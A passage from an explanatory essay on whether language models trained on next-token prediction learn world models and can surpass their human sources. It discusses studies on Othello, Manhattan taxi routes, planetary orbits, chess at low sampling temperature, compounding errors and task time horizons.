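To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so lower is better and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, clearly worse but still far better than guessing. The probes tended to put the missing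 country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They couldn't rule out that the model instead has many overlapping categories, such as regions within and across countries.

The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for Othello, because it comes from one neuron and three examples. In the smallest Llama-2 model, researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, books and films. They gave the model the name of a famous work followed by "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. Changing the value changed which decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

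*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a different kind of probe on the same data and the same small model. The probe looks for a *manifold*, a curve or surface running through the model's many internal dimensions, rather than a straight line along which the years are arranged. It found manifolds for both the release dates of works from 1950 to 2020 and the locations of places in the United States.

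Anthropic also found curves in a 2025 study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. When lines have a limited width, predicting where one ends requires a count of the characters already in it. Nothing in the text gives this count, and tokens vary in length, so the model has to keep track of it.

As Scott Alexander describes the study on Astral Codex Ten, Claude represents the character count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected length of the line by an operation like rotating one helix against another. Six dimensions are a compromise. A separate internal feature for each possible count would need about a hundred, while a single feature that grew with the count would need only one, but the model can't handle that feature's values finely enough. Alexander calls this explanation "extremely half-hearted", so the details deserve some caution.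 Still, counting characters is a clear case of a commercial language model keeping track of something that its text never states.

### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual tests for a world model are too easy to pass. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 doesn't track the board at all, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

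They proved that a model recovers the whole structure of a world like this if it identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible legal sequence. But a model that is nearly right about next tokens may still be far from recovering the structure, because two different states can allow the same moves for many steps before their legal moves differ.

Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One set of texts contained the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. A second contained shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third contained random wandering. The team trained transformers from scratch on each set.

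Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection from the models' internal activity.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as leading to the same place. If it does, it should allow the same continuations after both. They also replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might require, and checked whether it still reached its destination, to which a legal route was always available.

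| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same place treated alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

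The test of whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike is very strict. A continuation counts as possible if the model gives each of its turns a probability above 1%, and the model fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is possible after one route but not the other. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would be enough to fail it. So the model trained on random wandering could fail half of these tests and still cope with nearly any detour. The detour results confirm that something was badly wrong with the other two models.

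The team also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding an imaginary street only when a route required one. Even for the model trained on random wandering, the map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. When the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Occasional random errors on top of a correct map therefore do not explain the model's mistakes.

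The shortest-route data contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, because a driver following a shortest route never makes one. Even a perfect predictor of that data could therefore do anything after a detour without raising its loss. The model's failure on detours shows that it hadn't learned a general map, which would have let it handle them easily, but not that it was bad at its training task or that learning the map would have made it much better at it.

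### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) examines whether a transformer that has learned to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explains tides and falling apples.

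A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns, with the positions turned into tokens, to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Instead of probing this model, they gave it a small amount of further training on a new task and looked at how it generalised. Someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples to learn to calculate the force on a planet. The team gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The correct formula is

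*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. A simple method that had the true positions, velocities and masses led to the right formula every time.

Part of the task may have been unfair. A planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained almost no information about one of the masses in the formula. But this can't fully explain the result, because the team also got a nonsensical formula when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass.

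Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello. They took models that nearly always predicted legal moves and trained them further to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but many of these left the set of legal moves unchanged, so the models had apparently recovered enough of the board to work out the next move. On the study's main measure of whether a model treats identical boards alike, a transformer scored 0.70 with prediction training and 0.71 without it. Yet the models had learned a good deal about the board. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, accuracy was 96% with prediction training and 75% without it.

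A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, but did not label these numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three. The test covered only five solar systems, and it may have measured the models' ability to recognise when to use a law more than their knowledge of it.

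In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the orbit model's failure to its tokens. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn the order of thousands of positions before it could calculate any distance. Liu and colleagues found that the original model had only partly learned this order, and that a circular orbit came out as four blurry clumps.

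They trained new transformers on simpler data, with the coordinates given as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up when the model fed its predictions back in as input, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the training inputs largely fixed this.

What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When they were given the last 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they were given only the last two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to give a planet's location and velocity, which are all that is needed to predict its motion with Newton's law.

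The transformer with the ellipses predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Here better prediction led away from the deeper law. Liu and colleagues contrast such "curve-fitting" with real understanding, but this seems to undervalue Kepler's account. In a simulation where planets don't pull on one another, every orbit is an ellipse, and a model that tracks the ellipse is tracking a fact about the world. Predicting the data did not require the force law. If some planets had passed close to one another, ellipses would have given wrong predictions, and learning about forces would have helped a model more.

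### When accurate steps don't add up

A more general objection is that a world model should be able to simulate many steps, so predicting one step ahead isn't enough. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, September 2026) makes this case about systems that predict the next internal state as a single point and score that prediction by squared error.

In one example, a number keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives a random nudge. A predictor trained on single steps learned the 90% almost exactly. Its squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. The true figure gives the same errors, so the error grows because of the nudges, not because of a flaw in what the predictor learned. But if a predictor outputs only the average, its simulated future leaves out the nudges and moves smoothly towards zero, while the real number keeps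 fluctuating.

Predicting an average and feeding it back in can also give the wrong average after more than one step. Suppose a sequence starts at 0, and each new value is the square of the last one, plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average after one step is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 for the second step. The true average after two steps is 1, because squaring makes both positive and negative noise positive, so they no longer cancel out.

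Neither problem applies directly to language models. They sample from their probabilities, so the randomness stays in. The probability of a whole text is also exactly the product of its next-token probabilities:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)

A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore produce whole texts with exactly the right frequencies, however long they were.

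Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is encouraging for next-token prediction. A point moves around a circle, but the predictor receives only its horizontal position, which doesn't show whether the point is moving left or right. Given only the current position, the predictor had an error of 0.778 at sixteen steps. Given the last eight positions, it had an error of 0.056, even though training still scored only single-step predictions. A language model also receives a long stretch of earlier text. The objection that still applies is that small errors can lead an imperfect model into situations where it makes larger ones, as with the planets that fell into the sun.

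### How both sets of results can hold

A predictor could contain a patchwork of local rules, each reliable in the situations it was learned from, without one set of rules that covers everything. Such a patchwork gives nearly the same answers as an accurate model of the world where training examples are dense, but different answers where examples are rare or absent.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model chooses a legal turn 99.9% of the time in familiar situations and 80% of the time in unfamiliar ones. It will complete a familiar 40-turn route without a mistake 96% of the time. If a detour makes the last ten turns unfamiliar, this falls to about 10%. Since rare situations barely affect the average loss, training puts very little pressure on the model to replace the patchwork with a map.

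This explains why a probe can succeed on a network that fails at detours. The taxi models had to represent the current intersection to predict a good turn, so a probe could find it. But the training routes to a given destination were so similar that the models didn't have to represent an intersection the same way regardless of how the driver got there.

It also explains why the training data made such a difference. In the 2024 study's tests of the original Othello networks, the one trained on random games passed almost perfectly. It treated identical boards alike 98% of the time, and with half of its moves replaced by other legal moves, it still played legally to the end in 99% of games. A second network, trained on human championship games, never passed the identical-boards test, and with one move in ten replaced, it completed only 5% of games legally. Random play reaches many strange positions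 that rarely come up in expert games, where players choose from a narrow range of sensible moves.

The amount of training data also differed, but that alone probably doesn't explain the results. The championship network had about 112,000 training games and the other had 20 million, and the largest set of taxi routes also came from random wandering. However, the model trained on routes with simulated traffic handled detours slightly worse than the model trained on plain shortest routes, even though it had ten times as many examples and many more weights.

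Large language models are similarly uneven. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They then gave it pairs of different clue lists that allowed exactly the same arrangements. In 79% of cases, GPT-4 accepted some further clue after one list and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may well do better, but the result shows that a model can solve a kind of puzzle perfectly without keeping a consistent record of which arrangements are still possible.

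### Does training find the underlying structure?

Sutskever's argument holds only if training finds the structure behind the text whenever that is easier than memorising the text. The Othello results show that this can happen: a network trained only on moves formed an internal representation of the board, used it to choose moves, and could apply it to positions that cannot occur in a real game. These results and the belief states found in transformers trained on hidden Markov models refute the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics.

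The taxi and orbit results count against the stronger claim that accurate prediction guarantees a model of the true causes. A simpler rule can replace the real law and still be almost perfectly accurate on the training data, as with the partial rules for addition. What a predictor learns depends on how varied the data are, how the tokens divide up the world, and how much earlier text it can see. A weaker and safer premise is that predictors tend to learn whatever structure improves prediction across the situations in their training data.

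Human writing shares features with both kinds of training data. Like taxi drivers and Othello champions, writers have a purpose, and they rarely describe what happens after pointless moves. But they also report accidents, correct mistakes, imagine alternatives and approach the same fact from many angles. A language model's knowledge should therefore be more coherent on subjects that people have written about in many different ways than on those they have nearly always written about in the same way.

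More text and larger models can also fill in some of the gaps. Gurnee and Tegmark found better maps in larger models for every region they tested. The biggest relative improvement was in New York City, the area with the most obscure places. There, the share of variation the probe explained rose from 22% in the smallest Llama-2 model to 36% in the largest.

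## Can a predictor of human text write better than the humans did?

A model can learn a great deal about the world and still write no better than the people who wrote its training text. Training rewards it for predicting what they wrote, including their mistakes. The argument for a human limit is therefore much stronger when applied to how well the model writes than to how much intelligence prediction can require.

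### A better answer can be a worse prediction

Suppose nine people in ten give the same wrong answer to a question and the tenth gives the right one. A model that assigns those answers probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 99% to the right answer and 1% to the popular wrong one has an average loss of about 4.1, so training would push it towards the first model's probabilities.

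Getting better at prediction doesn't help, because it only makes the mistakes in the model's samples more like people's.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a proof. Imagine *k* experts who can all answer every question, and a text in which a randomly chosen expert gives each answer. The predictor with the lowest loss outputs the average of the experts' probabilities:

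*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

Here *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. If each answer has a score, the predictor's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 can't have a higher expected score than the best expert. This holds even with unlimited data and a perfect learner.

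The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, which is seldom true of real writing. Suppose doctors are always right about medicine and lawyers about law, and each guesses among seven answers in the other field. On a test that is half medicine and half law, a doctor or a lawyer would score 57%. But if doctors wrote all the medical text and lawyers all the legal text, a perfect predictor of both would score 100%, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues note that a predictor might surpass its experts without this assumption, but leave the analysis to later work. So the limit applies much more to how good a model can be within one subject than to how many subjects it can be good at.

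### Imitation and experience

Silver and Sutton worry more about wrong ways of thinking than about wrong answers. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits. An agent trained on text from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that can't do this, however sophisticated, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

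Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in post-training when experts score a model's suggestions without trying them out. If the experts underrate a good idea, the model learns not to propose it. Silver and Sutton would rather base the score on real-world results, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

The historical examples support the argument only in part. Some of these changes did depend on new measurements. But astronomers had published evidence that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity more than fifty years before Einstein completed his own in 1915. A model trained to predict the physics papers of 1910 would still have produced mostly Newtonian accounts of gravity, because that's what physicists were writing, so its output would have been less accurate than the published evidence allowed.

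Silver also argued, in a talk that Physics World reported, that giving AI the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. This objection doesn't depend on any ceiling, so someone could agree with it and still expect human knowledge to make a model highly capable.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that language models mimic people who have a model of the world without having one themselves. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He added that they have no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel objected that next-token prediction does predict what comes next, and that training adjusts the model when the actual token is unexpected. Sutton replied that the next token is "what they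 should say", not what the world does in response.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that this kind of training "magically transmutes observations into behavior", which helps explain why Patel and Sutton disagreed. During training, the letter "a" in a text is an observation, and the model's prediction of it can be right or wrong. When someone later uses the model, the same prediction makes it output an "a". Patel was talking about training, while Sutton was talking about use.

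Byrnes thinks nothing in the human brain works like this. Hearing a word and moving your mouth to say it are different things, and people copy others only when they want to. You may take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, but probably not if someone you despise does.

Sutton's claim that models can't predict what will happen seems too strong, since predicting a news story can mean forecasting an event. But he is right that next-token training never checks whether the model's own answers are true. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions and have the goal of finding a proof, but he says the physical world has to be learned.

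Patel also suggested that imitation could be a good starting point for learning from experience, as it is in human cultures. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Young hunters copy their elders and make small changes, and the skill improves over generations. Sutton accepted this account but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". The example partly supports both positions, because hunters learn most of the skill by copying but find out which changes are improvements by trying them.

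In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The interview is about a company the two have founded to build agents that learn continuously.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that superhuman abilities will come mainly from experience. But when a current language model outputs something as part of a skilful plan, he says, 99% of the explanation is that humans would output it in similar circumstances. To illustrate, he guesses that a model might produce a difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ when its weights are random, 0.1% after prediction training, and 30% after post-training. Prediction training then accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%.

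Even if Byrnes is right about the 99%, models might still exceed humans. He warns that the word "similar" is imprecise, because a model has to generalise to new circumstances and may not do so as a person would. The training text also includes fiction and dumps of data, so it isn't just a record of human behaviour. His main concern is safety. He thinks current models mostly seem nice because they imitate people, and that systems whose abilities came from reinforcement learning alone would lack this protection.

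### Asking for someone wiser

In 2023, Patel put the argument for a human limit to Sutskever, who disputed it but granted that it looks right on the surface. Sutskever proposed asking a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might be able to extrapolate from the people it has learned about. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of regular people. He argued that a model that can infer what drives them should also be able to work out what someone with different characteristics would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

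In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus made the related argument that a model can learn things from a dataset that even its most capable author didn't know, because the texts together imply things about the world that none of them contains alone.

For example, suppose three people in a valley each note in a diary where they stood and how many seconds passed between a flash of lightning and the thunder. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so each delay gives a distance, and the three distances show where the lightning struck. None of the three people knew the location, but a model that works it out can predict the delay in a fourth person's diary, so next-token training rewards working out the location.

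janus added that this knowledge may be hard to extract. If the fourth person goes on to wonder in the diary where the lightning struck, the best prediction of the next line is a vague guess such as "somewhere behind the hill". A model could know the exact spot and still write the guess. So janus's argument raises the ceiling of the data without raising the ceiling of the output by the same amount.

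Sutskever's suggestion has a similar problem, because most descriptions of great wisdom were written by people of ordinary wisdom. Text that begins with a brilliant doctor announcing a cure for ageing is usually from a novel or an advertisement. The better a model predicts such text, the more likely it is to continue it as a novelist or advertiser would.

A prompt can still improve the output without any extrapolation. If the prompt looks like the start of a paper by a leading expert, the most likely continuation is much better than the average web page. But this only reaches the level of the best existing writers, and going beyond them would require extrapolation. Suppose a model is trained on chess games that each start with the players' ratings, none above 1500, and is then asked to continue a game between players rated 2000. The model may have learned how play changes as ratings rise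 and continue the trend, or it may play much as it would for a rating of 1500. Both would give the same training loss, because no game in the data has a rating of 2000.

Whether a model can extrapolate to a wiser writer than those in its training data depends on how it generalises. In the earlier experiments, Othello-GPT predicted legal moves even on boards that no real game could produce, while the taxi models failed after a few unexpected turns. Such extrapolation is therefore possible, but low loss doesn't guarantee it.

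In an April 2023 comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting it. He suggested having a model forecast how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, an important part of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons that they work for people.

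Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, since a model has learned a lot that people don't know about news stories. A near-perfect predictor would hardly need the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before models became that good, so the answer has to come from experiments.

If a model reasons mainly by predicting what a person would write next, each step is only as good as a human step, though a long enough series of ordinary valid steps can still prove a theorem that nobody has proved. If it reasons mainly to make those predictions more accurate, it may compute better answers than it writes. For example, the model trained on children's homework may have worked out the right sum before writing the pupil's wrong one. Developers could then get better answers without teaching the model anything, by changing how they choose outputs from its probabilities.

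### Removing mistakes by lowering the temperature

Suppose chess players face a position with seven possible moves. Each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 will also choose the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability becomes

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 = 73%

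If the computer always plays the most likely move, it picks the best one every time and plays better than every player it learned from, although the model and its loss haven't changed. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, because they agree on the best move more often than on any particular mistake.

But suppose the position contains a trap. The players fall into it 50% of the time, find the best move 30% of the time, and choose each of the other five moves 4% of the time. The vote then favours the trap.

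| Temperature | Best move when mistakes are scattered | Best move when players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the model's most likely answer does. This works, for example, when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. It also works when several specialists each know part of a subject and guess at the rest. Their guesses are spread over all the answers, so in each part the specialist's answer is the most likely one.

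They tested this with about a billion human games from the chess site Lichess. They removed all games with players rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, then trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the remaining games one character at a time. The training data included the moves and the result of each game, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which the team had rated on the same scale. A model could attempt illegal moves, but it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. This put the model with a cap of 1000 up to 500 points above the best players in its data. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

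The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-cap model had played at the lowest temperature, and used Stockfish to compare its moves with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. The low-temperature moves raised its chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then making one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their blunders.

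Lowering the temperature doesn't come close to removing all the players' mistakes. At a temperature of 1, 23% of moves matched Stockfish's first choice, and at the lowest temperature 30% did. The share would have reached 100% if the mistakes had been as scattered as in the first chess example. Stockfish's second choice is often nearly as good as its first, so not every mismatch is a mistake. Even so, the move these players were most likely to make was usually not the best one.

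Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500-cap model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a 2000-rated player with random mistakes. The 1500-rated player's games don't contain what the 2000-rated player knows, so no vote can recover it. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves indeed varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

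That measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Another possible explanation is that a model with 50 million weights that isn't given the board position can't play much above a rating of 1500, whatever its data. All three results would fit that explanation too, and the variety of the players' moves can't rule it out.

Most middle-game positions are unique, so the model usually has no record of what players did in the same position. It has to estimate what a crowd of players would do from what they did in similar ones. In a plot of the model's internal activity, positions that Stockfish gave similar winning chances tended to lie close together. The model had apparently learned something about which side was ahead, which may help it make these estimates, even though its task was to predict the moves of players who often misjudged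 this. The plot is weak evidence for Christiano's first possibility, that a model may know more than the people it predicts.

The team also tried lower temperatures with language models of 163 million to 7 billion weights, and the models got better at answering questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that lowering the temperature can remove a model's random errors in ordinary language, but the team didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

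### Mistakes that everyone makes

People share many of their mistakes. If most writers repeat the same false belief about history, a lower temperature makes a model more likely to repeat it. Silver and Sutton's examples of outdated physics are also shared mistakes. In 1600, most people who had written about astronomy placed the Earth at the centre, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong.

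Text sometimes contains the evidence needed to correct a shared mistake. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued that a model trained to predict human chess could only learn to play human chess. Another replied that text often reports an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, a user could start the prompt with "This is a game which white wins" and ask for the moves.

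In the position with the trap, suppose players go on to win 30% of games after falling into it, 70% after the best move and 50% after any other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player who won had chosen the best move is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.21 / 0.46 = 46%

The probability that the winner had fallen into the trap is 33%. The best move is now the most likely, so sampling at a low temperature would select it every time. It was not the players' most common choice, so a vote among them would not have selected it, but the results of their games contained the information needed to identify it.

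This is a modest version of what Sutskever and janus had in mind, without the imaginary genius. It requires text that records how things turned out and a model that has learned how results depend on moves. Because some winners were lucky, a model that predicts their moves may still choose a gamble that works only if the opponent blunders.

Finding a good move that no player ever makes is harder. Neither a vote nor a record of results can favour a move that isn't in the data, unless the model generalises well enough to find it. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, did find new strategies in chess and Go, but by playing against itself and learning from the results.

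## Limits that come from the learner

Choosing outputs well doesn't help a model whose predictions are bad. Several well-known criticisms hold that language models can't become accurate enough, or can't stay accurate over a long piece of work, however much the task rewards accuracy. Most of these criticisms date from 2023 to 2025, so they can be checked against newer models.

### Errors that build up

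In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put up a slide saying that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed". He explained why in a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is *e* for every token, and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still reasonable is

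(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, the probability of a correct answer is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun himself called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption".

Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the exponential error-compounding argument. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the question is whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from.

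Even if they are, the formula is less gloomy than it looks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is 99% accurate per step completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task half the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

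Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

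So the errors weren't independent, because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the team put more wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. Much larger models had the same weakness, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. This is sensible behaviour for a text predictor, because a writer who has made many mistakes will probably make more.

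Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did about equally well at turn 100, regardless of what share of their earlier answers was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models no longer had access to their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn from scratch.

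LeCun's other assumption, that a model never recovers, matters even more. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) considers a model that revises its answer in rounds. If *c* is the probability that a right answer stays right and *r* is the probability that a wrong one gets fixed, the chance of being right after round *t* is

*P*ₜ = *c* *P*ₜ₋₁ + *r* (1 − *P*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model starts with a right answer and *c* is 99%. If *r* is zero, the formula is the same as LeCun's, and the chance of being right falls to 37% after 100 rounds. If the model fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time, the chance settles at 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.2), or 95%.

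*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and its results on long outputs depend on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable if the output has to match a reference text token by token, but it doesn't fit a model that writes "17 × 6 = 112, no, 102" and then gives the right final answer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens can't ruin an answer. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and treat the rest as nearly free of error once there is enough context. If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are decisive and each has a 1% error rate, the answer stays correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token were decisive. But if the share stays at 9%, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 decisive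 ones and stays correct only 0.01% of the time, so the decline is still exponential. Their hypothesis that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text would avoid this, but a stable share of 9% would contradict it.

A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* accepted that a model's output becomes less and less like its training data as it gets longer, but denied that it must become incoherent or false.

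The best test is whether models can finish long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*: the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working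 week.

If a task like that requires 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code, a model that never corrects an error would need an error rate below seven per million tokens to succeed half the time. More likely, models make plenty of errors and fix many of them, since running a program reveals many of its faults.

The exact horizons deserve some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The finding is also further evidence against a constant error rate, under which a model that completed 90% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones.

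### A shortcut that hides the problem

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue that compounding error is less worrying than training that fails to produce a good next-token predictor. A program that checks the model's work and backtracks can fix occasional errors if the model predicts each token well, but it can't help a model that never learned to do so. They built a very simple task on which training fails in this way.

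The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, which has a central point with several arms. Take a star with two arms, 12–5–31–8 and 12–20–2–44. The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

31→8, 12→20, 5→31, 2→44, 12→5, 20→2; start 12, goal 44

The right answer is 12, 20, 2, 44. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 44. The only link to 44 comes from 2, and the only link to 2 comes from 20, so the first step from 12 must be to 20.

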